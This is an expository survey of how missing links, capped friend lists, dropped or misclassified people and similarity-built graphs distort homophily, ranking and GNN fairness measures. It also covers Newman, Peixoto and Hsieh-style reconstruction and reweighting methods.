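Neuhäuser and colleagues repeated the experiment on five real networks: Brazilian sexual contacts, a dating site, GitHub followers, computer science co-authors and physics citations. The networks have about 1,000 to 185,000 nodes, and their minorities make up 5% to 43% of the nodes. The results mostly matched those from simulated networks with similar mixing. In the co-author network, the effect of attribute-based errors levelled off once $\rho$ had fallen to about 0.7. Inverse Jaccard noise, which had hardly mattered in the simulations, put women at a disadvantage there, because co-authors form tight clusters and so there were many more links for this error to delete.

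The real networks are weaker evidence than they look. The dating site's data did not include gender, so earlier researchers assumed that most relationships were heterosexual and split the users into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The network's strong heterophily ($r=-0.84$) therefore partly results from this split. The article also lists a negative $r$ but a positive modularity for both GitHub and the co-author network. Modularity is the numerator of $r$, so the two must have the same sign. The positive sign fits the article's description of the co-author network as moderately homophilic.

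Four small networks from the Copenhagen Networks Study, built from students' Facebook friendships, texts, calls and physical proximity, gave similar results. The choice of $k$ also made little difference in the one case tested, majority errors at $h=0.25$ and $h=0.75$.

Neuhäuser and colleagues looked at the top 1% of the ranking, and their finding that uniform loss is harmless probably doesn't extend far below that. In the earlier estimate for a 10% node sample, where everyone loses the same fraction of contacts on average, the minority lost far more ground in the top 10% than in the top 1%. The simulations also deleted links independently, whereas a person who hides a friend list removes many links at once, and they did not test spurious links. They are most useful for showing how large an error could be. They cannot show which error a given dataset contains, and the researchers stress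 that different biases can leave the same traces.

### Surveys that limit the number of friends

Surveys often lose links by design, because the questionnaire has room for only a few names. *Dyadic data analysis with amen* (2015), a guide to software for network data, gives the example of Add Health, which asked US students to name and rank up to five friends of each sex. A student who named four boys did not consider any other boy a friend, but a student who named five may have had other male friends whom the form had no space for.

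Suppose everyone in the constructed network names five of their real friends, chosen at random. Everyone's list is now the same length, so the lists no longer show that B's members have more friends. B's members are still named more often, 5.4 times on average against 4.9 for A's, but their lead shrinks from 14% to 9%. A larger share of their friends leave them out because half of those friends are in B, where people have more friends to choose from. The odds ratio, computed from who names whom, is still 6, because the limit reduces each group's links to A and to B by the same proportion.

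But people tend to name their closest friends first. Suppose that, of the five friends each person names, members of A name on average 4.5 from A and 0.5 from B, while members of B name 3.5 from B and 1.5 from A. The cross-group share of the named links falls to 14% and the odds ratio rises to 21. These links would represent close friendships accurately but friendships in general poorly.

A separate cap for each group biases the result the other way. A girl with eight female friends and three male ones has 27% cross-sex friendships. On Add Health's form she can name only five of the girls but all three boys, so her recorded share is 37.5%. Add Health could therefore understate segregation by sex among students with many friends, but not among those with few.

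Statistical models of friendship can also give misleading estimates if they ignore the cap. *Likelihoods for fixed rank nomination networks* (2012) compares a model that treats every unnamed person as a non-friend with one that allows for the cap and uses the rankings. The simpler model estimates some effects reasonably well but can mislead about how a person's own characteristics affect the number of friends they name, as illustrated by an analysis of several Add Health schools that included students' ethnicity and grades. Group differences in sociability are this type of effect, so capped lists are a poor basis for comparing how many friends two groups have.

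Economists have studied the same problem in estimating peer effects, the influence of friends on a person's behaviour. *Name Your Friends, but Only Five?* (Griffith, 2022) found that caps on the number of friends people can name are widespread in network data. Under an assumption about the order in which people name friends, these caps make estimated peer effects too small. An earlier version, *How Many Friends Do You Have?*, found this bias in Add Health and in data from an experiment in rural Nepal.

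### People whose group is unknown

A dataset can include a person but not their gender, age or ethnicity. Researchers usually drop such people, which has the same effect as if they had never joined. A group's coverage is then the fraction of its members whose group is known, and the formulas for missing people apply.

Wagner and colleagues dropped users without an age from Pokec, the Slovak social network on which they tested their samplers. This cut the network from 1,632,640 users to 1,138,314 (30%) and from 22.3 million links to 15.0 million (33%). If the dropped users had been typical, about 51% of the links would have gone, because a link is kept only if both users gave an age. The much smaller loss suggests that people who withheld their age had fewer friends. If they mixed at random with other users, they averaged about 16 friends and the others about 32.

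Dropping users who withhold their age removes many of the least-connected users, so the typical user in the remaining network looks more sociable than they are. The effect on a comparison of age groups depends on which users withhold their age, and the data cannot show this. If older users do so more often, the older minority is larger in the full network than the 18.8% in the reduced one, and its share of the top ranks is a worse result than it appears.

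The network also depends on which attribute a researcher studies. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of Pokec with 1.20 million users and 8.3 million links for gender, and one with 0.76 million users and 4.2 million links for age. Both versions include only mutual friendships. A claim based on these versions that Pokec is more segregated by age than by gender compares two partly different sets of people.

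Some people are left out because the categories don't fit them. Schaefer et al., in *Some Birds Have Mixed Feathers*, note that homophily studies have nearly always assigned multiracial people to a single race or put them in an "other" or "multiracial" category. Multiracial people make up about 10% of the US population, and that share is growing. If someone with a Black and a white parent has friends of both races, labelling that person Black makes their friendships with white people cross-group links and their friendships with Black people within-group links. Labelling them white reverses both.

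### Guessed labels

When a person's group is unknown, researchers often guess it from names, photos or posts instead of dropping the person. Wrong guesses can distort a network measure even if the dataset contains every person and every link.

Suppose a classifier puts 20% of each group in the wrong group, and its errors are independent of each other. In the constructed network, it labels $0.8\times20+0.2\times80=32$ people as B, although B has only 20 members. A friendship within A stays in its category only if the classifier labels both people correctly, which has probability $0.8^2=0.64$. It becomes a cross-group link with probability 0.32 and a link within B with probability 0.04. The expected counts are

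$$\begin{aligned}
L'_{AA}&=0.64\times600+0.16\times200+0.04\times100=420,\\
L'_{AB}&=0.32\times600+0.68\times200+0.32\times100=360,\\
L'_{BB}&=0.04\times600+0.16\times200+0.64\times100=120.
\end{aligned}$$

The cross-group share rises from 22% to 40%, $r$ falls from 0.36 to 0.10, and the odds ratio falls from 6 to 1.6, so a clearly segregated network looks nearly mixed. Rankings also look more equal. If the true minority share of the top $k$ is $R$, the labelled share is $0.2+0.6R$, so a 20% minority with 5% of the top places seems to have 23% of them.

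Berry and colleagues measured this in simulated networks of 10,000 people with a 20% minority and strong homophily. At a 20% error rate, the minority appeared to be about 30% of the population. Coleman's homophily index, which was 0.42 on average, was underestimated by 0.35. Tripling the sample size hardly reduced the error, since a larger sample contains the same proportion of wrong labels.

If the error rates are known, researchers can solve the three equations for the true counts. In the constructed network, this recovers the true counts of 600, 200 and 100 from the recorded counts of 420, 360 and 120. In the simulations, the corrected homophily estimates were off by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136. However, the correction increases chance variation. For a group's population share, the variance rises by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the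 error rate in both groups. This factor is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. At a 30% error rate, the uncorrected estimate of the within-group share of links was more accurate overall. Berry and colleagues also assume that the error rates are known exactly, but in practice researchers estimate them from people whose group they have checked.

The equations also fail if errors cluster in the network. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labels everyone called Leslie a woman because most people with that name are women. If the Leslies in one community are mostly men, the classifier mislabels people who know each other.

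Using probabilities instead of firm labels does not remove the problem. Suppose a model correctly gives each of two friends a 70% chance of being a woman. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 49% chance that both are women. But if friends tend to resemble each other in ways the model cannot observe, the true chance might be 60%, and the product understates homophily. *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) lists this as one of three sources of bias. The others are errors that vary with a person's degree, and training on a sample of people when the measure concerns links.

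In simulated networks of 4,000 people, the true group was checked for 500 people and predicted for the rest. A model that predicted each person's group once underestimated homophily by about 7.5%. A second model made a separate prediction for each of a person's contacts, using the contact's features as well, and underestimated homophily by about 2.5%. The two models had similar accuracies, 85.9% and 86.7%, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the homophily estimate. In one simulation in the 2020 draft, however, a model without network information overestimated homophily by 9 to 11%.

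Predicting the category of each link directly removed the bias, provided the model was trained on a random sample of links and used the inverse of each person's degree as a predictor. This method gave noisier estimates than the contact-by-contact model when homophily was weak. These biases are not directly comparable with the larger 0.35 error in the 2018 simulations, because the 2021 study measures the average fraction of friends in a person's own group, without adjusting for group size, and assumes that the true size of the group is known. A researcher who has to estimate the size of a small minority with the same classifier also faces the larger error.

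## Links in the benchmark datasets for fair graph learning

Missing people and links also affect the predictions of graph neural networks (GNNs), because these models take the links as input. Most tests of whether GNNs treat groups alike use the same few datasets, and in three of the most common ones the links do not record relationships.

### How a GNN uses links, and how researchers score it

A GNN combines each person's features, such as age and income, with those of their neighbours, often by averaging. Each layer repeats this step, so after two layers a person's representation also reflects their neighbours' neighbours.

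This averaging can make group membership easier to infer. Suppose a feature averages 0 in group A of the constructed network and 1 in group B, and individuals vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Replacing each person's value with the average over their friends moves the groups' averages closer together, to 0.14 and 0.5. But it shrinks the variation between individuals even more, to a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the gap between the groups grows from 1 to about 1.4 standard deviations. If the dataset keeps 90% of within-group friendships and only 50% of cross-group ones, the gap grows to about 2 standard deviations. A model that isn't given group membership can therefore infer it from the links, and more easily if cross-group links are missing.

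Researchers usually report two scores. Let $p_A$ be the share of group A that receives a positive prediction, such as an approved loan. Let $t_A$ be the same share among only those members of A whose true outcome is positive, such as people who would repay. With $p_B$ and $t_B$ as the matching shares for group B, the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference are

$$\Delta_{SP}=|p_A-p_B|,\qquad \Delta_{EO}=|t_A-t_B|.$$

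If a lender approves 70% of men and 55% of women, $\Delta_{SP}$ is 15 points. If it approves 80% of the men who would repay and 76% of the women who would, $\Delta_{EO}$ is 4 points. Perfect predictions have a $\Delta_{EO}$ of zero, but their $\Delta_{SP}$ equals the actual difference in outcomes between the groups.

### Where the links come from

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built three networks from tabular data. German covers 1,000 clients of a German bank, Bail covers 18,876 defendants released on bail in the United States, and Credit covers 30,000 credit card users. The tasks are to predict credit risk, bail outcomes and missed payments, and the groups are defined by gender, race and age, respectively.

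None of the tables recorded who knew whom. Agarwal and colleagues computed the similarity of each pair of people as 1/(1 + the distance between their features), and linked pairs whose similarity reached a set fraction of the maximum: 80% for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit. If the most similar pair are identical, the German rule links every pair within a distance of 0.25. As with message thresholds, a different cut-off gives a different network. The features include gender in German and age in Credit, so two people may be linked partly because they belong to the same group.

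Datasets with the same name can have different numbers of links. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,421,858 links for Credit, while *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 137,377 among the same number of people.

*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) took Pokec-z and Pokec-n from the Slovak social network Pokec. Each contains about 67,000 users from the two main regions of one province. *FairSample* (2024) names these regions as Zilinsky and Nitriansky. Users are grouped by region, and the task is to predict their field of work. Only 4.5% of the links in Pokec-z join the two regions, compared with about 46% if links were independent of region.

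Sampling by province removes every friendship with someone outside the province. The average user has about 18 links in Pokec-z and 16 in Pokec-n, compared with 27 in the whole network, so a third or more of their friendships are probably missing. Dai and Wang also dropped users with no remaining links. The scores are computed on even fewer people, because only about 10% of the users in Pokec-z have both a known region and a label for their work, according to counts in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025).

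The last dataset, NBA, covers 403 players in the American basketball league during the 2016–17 season. The groups are US and overseas players, and the task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary. Dai and Wang collected the players' relationships on Twitter, but researchers who use the dataset disagree about what its links mean. *BeMap* (2023) says two players are linked if one follows the other, while *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) describes the links as joining players with similar on-court statistics.

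### Models with and without links

Dai and Wang compared GNNs with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses each person's features but no links. A standard GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN), was more accurate than the MLP on all three platform datasets but had larger gaps between groups. On Pokec-z, for example, $\Delta_{SP}$ was 9.9 points for the GCN and 3.8 for the MLP. Dai and Wang attribute this to "linking bias", but their evidence is homophily, meaning that most links stay within groups. They did not compare the recorded links with the users' real relationships.

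Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on all six datasets, tuning each model and averaging five runs. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP and GCN | $\Delta_{SP}$, MLP and GCN | $\Delta_{EO}$, MLP and GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% and 71.5% | 7.3 and 36.7 | 3.3 and 28.8 |
| Bail | 88.1% and 84.5% | 0.8 and 7.4 | 4.4 and 4.3 |
| Credit | 76.9% and 73.6% | 2.3 and 11.5 | 1.8 and 9.6 |
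| Pokec-z | 65.2% and 69.4% | 2.8 and 4.8 | 1.9 and 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% and 70.2% | 6.6 and 7.8 | 8.7 and 11.6 |
| NBA | 67.3% and 72.0% | 4.0 and 2.0 | 0.8 and 3.3 |

On the three constructed networks, the links either did not improve the GCN's accuracy or reduced it, and they raised its statistical parity difference ($\Delta_{SP}$) by 7 to 29 points. The results on German vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the MLP and 11.6 for the GCN, but the difference between the models is much larger than this variation. On the platform datasets, the links improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points and changed $\Delta_{SP}$ by at most 2 points.

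On NBA, the GCN had the smaller $\Delta_{SP}$, but the comparison is too imprecise to show which model is fairer. The test set has about 200 players, roughly 50 of them from overseas, so the gap has a standard error of about 8 points from sampling alone. The deviations of about 1 point that Qian and colleagues report measure variation between training runs and don't account for the small number of players.

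German and Credit are also weak tests of accuracy. Since 70% of the German clients are good risks, a lender who approved everyone would be right 70% of the time and have no gap between groups. On Credit, predicting the same outcome for everyone would be right about 78% of the time, more often than either model.

Qian and colleagues conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for developing fair graph models. The problem also affects graph benchmarks outside fairness research. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024) tuned an MLP on seven popular graph datasets and found that links added little on five of them. On a network of Amazon products, tuning raised the MLP's accuracy from 44.9% to 82.6%, the same as a GCN's.

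### What the constructed links add

A link based on similar features mostly repeats information the model already has. Qian and colleagues report how the links divide between groups and outcomes, which is enough to compute the assortativity coefficient $r$ for each.

| Dataset | $r$ by group | $r$ by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.52 (gender) | 0.05 |
| Bail | 0.04 (race) | 0.50 |
| Credit | 0.56 (age) | 0.13 |

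On German, a client's neighbours reveal a lot about gender but almost nothing about credit risk, so averaging over them gives the GCN a clearer signal of gender without helping it predict risk. The pattern is the same but weaker on Credit. Most of the extra unfairness on these two datasets therefore comes from the similarity rule. The data contain no social ties, so this unfairness is not evidence that borrowers' social ties disadvantage women or young people.

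In Bail, by contrast, the links barely separate defendants by race. The real rates of the positive outcome differ by 7.5 points between the groups (41.4% and 33.9%), so perfect predictions would have about the same $\Delta_{SP}$ as the GCN, which scores 7.4. The two models also have nearly the same $\Delta_{EO}$, so Bail provides little evidence that the links made the predictions less fair.

Lina and Silva (2026), in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, reach a compatible conclusion by another method, modifying the features, the links or both so that an ordinary GCN would imitate a fairer model. They attribute the bias in NBA mainly to the features, and the bias in German to both features and links.

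### Which version of a model to report

A model's accuracy and fairness change during training, so researchers need a rule for choosing which version to report. Qian and colleagues applied three rules from earlier work to NIFTY, Agarwal and colleagues' fairness method, on the German dataset. Choosing the fairest version above set accuracy thresholds gave a $\Delta_{SP}$ of 2.6 points at 69.2% accuracy. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss (error on data held back from training) gave 8.2 points at the same accuracy. Choosing the version with the highest validation AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, gave 5.6 points at 61.6% accuracy.

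According to Qian and colleagues, the original NIFTY paper used the lowest-loss rule for its own method and the highest-AUC rule for Dai and Wang's FairGNN, so part of the reported difference between the methods may come from the rules. On NBA, the highest-AUC rule selected a version of FairGNN with 47.9% accuracy. That version gave every player the same prediction, so its gaps were exactly zero.

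Qian and colleagues propose one rule for choosing which version of a model to report, applied to all methods. Among versions whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score reach a cut-off, set between 90% and 95% of the best achieved, the rule selects the one with the smallest sum of $\Delta_{SP}$ and $\Delta_{EO}$. This makes comparisons fairer but favours small gaps, which may be one reason why their gaps on Pokec-z are smaller than those Dai and Wang reported.

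### Replacement datasets

Qian and colleagues built seven datasets on which links help prediction and also widen the gaps between groups. They include two fully simulated datasets and edited versions of German, Bail and Credit. To make New German, they deleted 4,000 random links between men with good credit and men with bad credit, and added 2,500 random links between people of the same gender and credit rating. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%, and its $\Delta_{SP}$ fell from 36.7 to 24.5 points. The MLP's results stayed the same because the clients and their features had not changed.

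This is the clearest demonstration that the measured unfairness depends on how researchers make the links. But Qian and colleagues used the true outcomes to decide which links to add and delete, so the links contain information about what the model is supposed to predict. The edited datasets are useful for testing whether a method can exploit helpful links while ignoring harmful ones, but not for estimating how unfair a real lender's model would be.

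The other two datasets come from Twitter. Sport has 3,508 basketball and baseball players, linked by who follows whom, and the task is to predict a player's sport without bias by race. The GCN was right 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the MLP, but its $\Delta_{SP}$ was 81 points. In this dataset, 92% of the white players play baseball and 93% of the Black players play basketball, so perfect predictions would have a $\Delta_{SP}$ of about 85 points, and a model can only reduce this gap by making mistakes. The GCN's $\Delta_{EO}$, a more sensible measure here, was 3.5 points, lower than the MLP's 9.0.

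Occupation has 6,951 users in computer science or psychology, and the groups are men and women. Qian and colleagues started from random users and added followers for up to six layers, so the dataset probably has the biases of a snowball sample.

Sasaki instead built networks of people from three public knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The largest network, from Wikidata, has 1.1 million people linked by relationships such as parent and child or siblings. These relationships are real, but the data include only those that someone thought worth recording. Women make up only 18% of the people with a known gender and occupation label. In tests of 96 combinations of fairness method, GNN and stopping rule, Sasaki found a clearer trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the knowledge graphs than on the older datasets.

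### Link prediction

In link prediction, the model predicts which pairs of people are linked or will be, as a friend suggestion system does. Researchers usually hide some of the recorded links, train on the rest, and check whether the model ranks the hidden links above pairs with no recorded link. A real friendship missing from the dataset is therefore treated as if it did not exist. Statistical parity in link prediction compares the rate of predicted links for same-group and mixed pairs.

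Suppose a dataset of the constructed network keeps 90% of within-group friendships and 50% of cross-group ones. A model that predicted every real friendship correctly would output 700 within-group and 200 cross-group links, but the dataset contains only 630 and 100 of them. The test would count 10% of the model's within-group predictions and 50% of its cross-group predictions as errors, while a model that reproduced the dataset would get a perfect score.

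The correct model predicts a link for 20.9% of same-group pairs and 12.5% of mixed pairs, a gap of 8.4 points. The model that reproduces the dataset has a gap of 12.6 points. A researcher who chose the model that scored as more accurate on the dataset would therefore choose the more segregated one, and might attribute the other model's lower score to a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Equal opportunity is more robust to missing links. It measures the fraction of recorded links a model finds, separately for within-group and cross-group links. If links are missing at random within each kind, the recorded ones are a fair sample of the real ones, and a given model's score is right on average. But a model trained on the incomplete data would still learn that cross-group links are rarer than they are.

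*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* tested how strongly fairness in link prediction depends on the shape of the network. Marey, Perez and colleagues based their simulations on three real networks of political blogs, Facebook friends and scientific co-authors. For each real network, they generated 1,024 networks that varied in group sizes and homophily, trained three standard models to recommend 10 links per person, and measured fairness on a hidden 20% of the links.

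A statistical model based on measures of network structure explained more than 90% of the variation in the fairness scores ($R^2 > 0.9$). Assortativity alone reached 81% to 97% of that $R^2$. Marey and colleagues then tested six fairness-aware methods on 256 networks of each type and found that fairness varied much more between networks than accuracy did. After they controlled for assortativity, other features were still related to statistical parity, including how mixed people's neighbourhoods are and how evenly the groups share the hubs. For equal opportunity, the direction of these relationships varied by model and type of network.

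The evidence that structure matters is strong, but the evidence for an effect beyond homophily is weaker. Within each type, the networks differ systematically only in group sizes and homophily, and $r$ depends on both. Networks with the same $r$ but different group sizes also differ in how strongly people prefer their own group, so some of the remaining effect may come from group sizes or homophily. Marey and colleagues did not simulate missing links, but their results suggest that errors that change a network's mixing would also change a method's fairness score, possibly with little change in its accuracy.

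### The criticised datasets in 2026

Researchers still use these datasets widely. Lu and colleagues tested their method on German, Credit, NBA, Pokec-n and Income, which links people in census data by similarity. *Grad2Fair* (2026) used Bail, Credit and both Pokec datasets, and calls all four "real-world" although it explains that similarity determines the links in the first two. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026), which includes link-prediction tests, also calls German a real-world dataset. But a model that predicts links on German is only predicting which pairs of clients passed the 80% rule.

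Lu and colleagues' method shows how this can mislead. During training, it randomly drops or weakens within-group links that involve a well-connected person or form part of a triangle. On Pokec-n, this reduces the influence of real friendships. On German, it partly undoes a step that Agarwal and colleagues added when they turned the table into a network, so it would be simpler to leave out all the links.

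Some recent work does include models without links. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) compares its methods with several such models, averaging over standard datasets. Its best graph method had an accuracy of 70.2% and a $\Delta_{SP}$ of 6.0 points. A method that ignores links and gives some training examples more weight than others had 70.3% and 5.2 points, so there was no sign that the links helped.

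The old datasets may still be worth keeping because they allow comparison with years of published results, and because few public networks include both a sensitive attribute and an outcome to predict. This shortage led Sasaki to build new datasets. Constructed links also have an advantage over platform data, because researchers know the rule that made them and can vary it to see how the fairness scores change. If a bank did link its clients by similarity and use a GNN to assess them, the large gap on German would be a warning about that system.

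These reasons justify using German, Bail and Credit to compare algorithms, provided that researchers report results from a well-tuned model that doesn't use the links and say how the links were made. They don't justify treating the results as evidence about discrimination in social networks. Pokec is better for that purpose, although its missing friendships and small share of labeled users limit the conclusions researchers can draw.

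## Correcting the distortion and testing how much it matters

A researcher who suspects that a dataset lacks cross-group links can try to reconstruct the missing links, reweight the recorded ones, calculate how large the losses would have to be to change the conclusion, or collect better data on some of the people. These options are ordered roughly from the strongest assumptions to the weakest.

### Observing the same pair more than once

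Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, assumes that each pair of people either has a real link or doesn't, and that researchers observe every pair several times. A real link shows up in any one observation with probability $\alpha$, the retention probability. A pair without a link shows up anyway with probability $\beta$, which here is the rate of spurious links. A fraction $\rho$ of all pairs have a real link. If a pair shows up in $E_{ij}$ of $N$ observations, the probability $Q_{ij}$ that it has a real link follows from the odds

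$$\frac{Q_{ij}}{1-Q_{ij}}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{E_{ij}}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{N-E_{ij}}.$$

Each sighting multiplies the odds by $\alpha/\beta$, and each observation without one multiplies them by $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$.

Nobody knows the three rates in advance, so Newman estimates them together with the links:

1. Start with random values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\rho$.
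2. Compute $Q_{ij}$ for every pair.
3. Update the rates. The new $\alpha$ is the share of observations in which a pair showed up, with each pair weighted by $Q_{ij}$. The new $\beta$ is the same share with weights $1-Q_{ij}$, and the new $\rho$ is the average of $Q_{ij}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The procedure can separate real links from chance encounters because linked pairs appear repeatedly, while most unlinked pairs appear once or never.

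Newman applied it to 96 US students whose phones recorded who was near whom on eight consecutive Wednesdays. The estimates were $\alpha=0.42$, $\beta=0.004$ and $\rho=0.034$. Unlinked pairs rarely met, but there were so many of them that about 23% of the pairs seen together on a given day had no real link. Putting Newman's rates into the formula gives these probabilities of a real link:

| Days on which the pair met | 1 day observed | 3 days observed | 8 days observed |
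|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 77% | 53% | 7% |
| 2 | | 99% | 93% |

A single meeting is much weaker evidence of a real link after eight days than after one, because two people with a real link would probably have met again. In this model, a "real link" is whatever makes two people meet repeatedly, which may be a shared timetable rather than a friendship.

In a second example, Newman used friendships from Add Health, where both students in each pair report whether they are friends. This version of the model has a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each student, since some people report more reliably than others. It implies that about one in three reported friendships doesn't exist. That figure depends on treating friendship as a yes-or-no fact, and some of the disagreement may come from students who use the word differently.

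Neither version lets the retention probability depend on whether a link crosses groups, which is the error that matters most for fairness. With repeated observations, researchers can estimate it separately for each kind of link. Take the simplest case, with two observations and no spurious links. If $n_1$ links show up once and $n_2$ show up twice, the estimated retention probability is

$$\hat r=\frac{2n_2}{2n_2+n_1}.$$

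Suppose each observation of the constructed network records 90% of the 700 within-group friendships and 50% of the 200 cross-group ones. On average, 567 within-group links appear in both observations and 126 in only one, so $\hat r=1134/1260=0.9$. For cross-group links the counts are 50 and 100, so $\hat r=100/200=0.5$. Dividing the total sightings of each type of link by $2\hat r$ recovers the 700 and the 200, and the cross-group share returns to 22.2%. A single observation would have given 13.7%.

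This method works only if the two observations miss links independently. Suppose instead that, of 200 pairs of cross-group friends, 100 always message each other on the platform and 100 never do. Then 100 links appear in both observations and none appear in only one, so the estimated retention probability is 100% and the other 100 friendships are missed. Two months of messages from one platform are therefore a poor pair of observations, because friends who use another channel are missing from both.

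*Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data* (Young, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) made the approach more general. The researcher specifies how the data depend on the links, how likely each link is before seeing the data, and what values the unknown rates could plausibly take. The paper's free software then generates thousands of networks consistent with the data. In an example with 13 dolphins, Young and colleagues estimated that linked pairs swam together 14.4 times on average and unlinked pairs 0.6 times, so nearly every pair was clearly linked or clearly unlinked. The method assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. Young and colleagues note that surveys that cap the number of friends break this assumption, because naming one friend leaves fewer places for others.

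A researcher should estimate a fairness measure by computing it on each generated network and averaging the results, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Peixoto (2018), in *Reconstructing networks with unknown and heterogeneous errors*, explains that the best estimate of such a measure generally differs from its value on the single best network. For example, if 100 within-group pairs each have a 60% chance of a link and 100 mixed pairs each have a 40% chance, the single best network links all the within-group pairs and none of the mixed pairs. Its cross-group share of links is zero, although the expected share is 40%.

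### Reconstruction from a single record

Most published datasets contain one observation of each pair. Peixoto's method can still reconstruct such a network by assuming that people fall into blocks, with a fixed chance of a link between any two blocks, and that errors strike everywhere at the same rates. If $\omega_{rs}$ is the true density of links between blocks $r$ and $s$, $p$ the chance of missing a real link and $q$ the chance of recording a spurious one, the recorded density is

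$$\omega'_{rs}=(1-p-q)\,\omega_{rs}+q.$$

The densest and sparsest blocks then limit the error rates $p$ and $q$. In the constructed network, 53% of the pairs within group B are linked, so $p$ can't be much above 47%. Only 12.5% of mixed pairs are linked, so $q$ can't be much above 12.5%. These limits are tighter when the densities differ more.

In tests, Peixoto treated real networks as the truth and added uniform errors. The reconstructions were closer to the truth than the damaged data over most of the range of error rates, even with one observation. The results on real data are harder to judge. For a map of a worm's nervous system with 2,345 recorded connections, the method estimated that about 40% of the real connections were missing, although the mappers were reasonably confident in their work. Peixoto points out that either the map is worse than its makers thought or the network has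 too little structure to rule out a high error rate.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this kind of reconstruction is possible. Chang, Kolaczyk and Yao proved that, under a simple error model, one cannot consistently estimate how common small patterns of links are from a single network with unknown error rates. Peixoto (2021), in *Is network reconstruction impossible?*, replied that their result amounts to assuming that all networks are equally likely beforehand, which is a strong and implausible assumption. If the data show a perfect grid, for instance, it is reasonable to conclude that there were few errors, because errors would have spoiled the grid. Stamm and colleagues take an intermediate position, that extracting errors from a single network is generally impossible without strong assumptions about how the network arose.

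The assumption of a uniform error rate is the one that matters for linking bias. If some kinds of link are more likely to be missed than others, the high density within group B no longer limits the loss rate between the groups, and the data again determine only the product of how common cross-group friendships are and how often they are recorded. If the loss rate is uniform and there are no spurious links, the cross-group share was already right on average. Reconstruction from a single record therefore helps little with the errors that distort group comparisons most. Peixoto allows error rates to vary across the network, but relies on repeated observations to estimate them. The free package described in graph-tool's *Uncertain network reconstruction* covers both cases, and a third in which the researcher supplies a probability for each link.

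### Weighting a sample that misses some groups more than others

When people are missing and not links, a simpler correction is available. Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks*, adapt a standard survey technique, in which researchers give extra weight to people from under-represented groups. They weight links instead, dividing each recorded count by the coverage of the two groups it joins, $\psi_t$ and $\psi_\ell$:

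$$\tilde L_{t\ell}=\frac{L'_{t\ell}}{\psi_t\,\psi_\ell}.$$

In the earlier case where half of group B was missing, the dataset had 600 links within A, 100 between the groups and 25 within B. Dividing these by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 recovers the original counts of 600, 200 and 100. Using the average coverage for everyone would leave the cross-group share at 13.8%. Triangles can be weighted in the same way, since they appear in the dataset only if all three people are in the sample. If respondents also name contacts outside the sample, a link is lost only when both people are missing, so the weights are closer to 1.

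The method requires the population size of each group. If the groups are combinations, such as young women or older men, it requires the size of each combination. Every group must have at least some members in the sample. The method doesn't require a model of how friendships form or knowledge of how people came to be missing, whereas the $1/d$ weights for random walks depend on the sampling procedure.

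Hsieh and colleagues tested the correction on a school network from Add Health, which they cut to 1,500 students in three racial categories of equal size. They then removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the students, mostly at rates that depended on race. When they removed 60%, the uncorrected average number of friends was 42% to 71% too low. Weighting by seniority, gender and race reduced the average error of every measure to at most 5.5%. Weighting by seniority alone did no better than assuming that students were missing at random, because seniority had little to do with how many friends students had. The low error with all three weights is partly due to the test's design, since race was one of the weights and also determined who was removed.

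Hsieh and colleagues then used the weights on data from 75 Indian villages, where researchers had surveyed roughly 35% of the residents about their contacts. People aged 30 to 50 made up 40% of the population but 54% of the sample. Hsieh and colleagues estimated, with and without the weights, how a village's network was related to its residents' work.

| Estimated effect | Uncorrected | Weighted |
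|---|---|---|
| Average number of contacts on employment | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Typical distance between people on working outside the village | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| Homophily by age on employment | 0.40 | −0.13 |

The first effect shrinks to a third, the second nearly quadruples and the third changes sign. Predicting the direction of these changes requires knowing who is missing. However, the weighted age effect of −0.13 has a standard error of 0.19, so the true effect could easily be zero, and none of the reported sign changes had statistically significant estimates both with and without weights. The evidence is strong that weighting changes the size of the estimates, but weaker that it turns a clear positive finding into a clear negative one.

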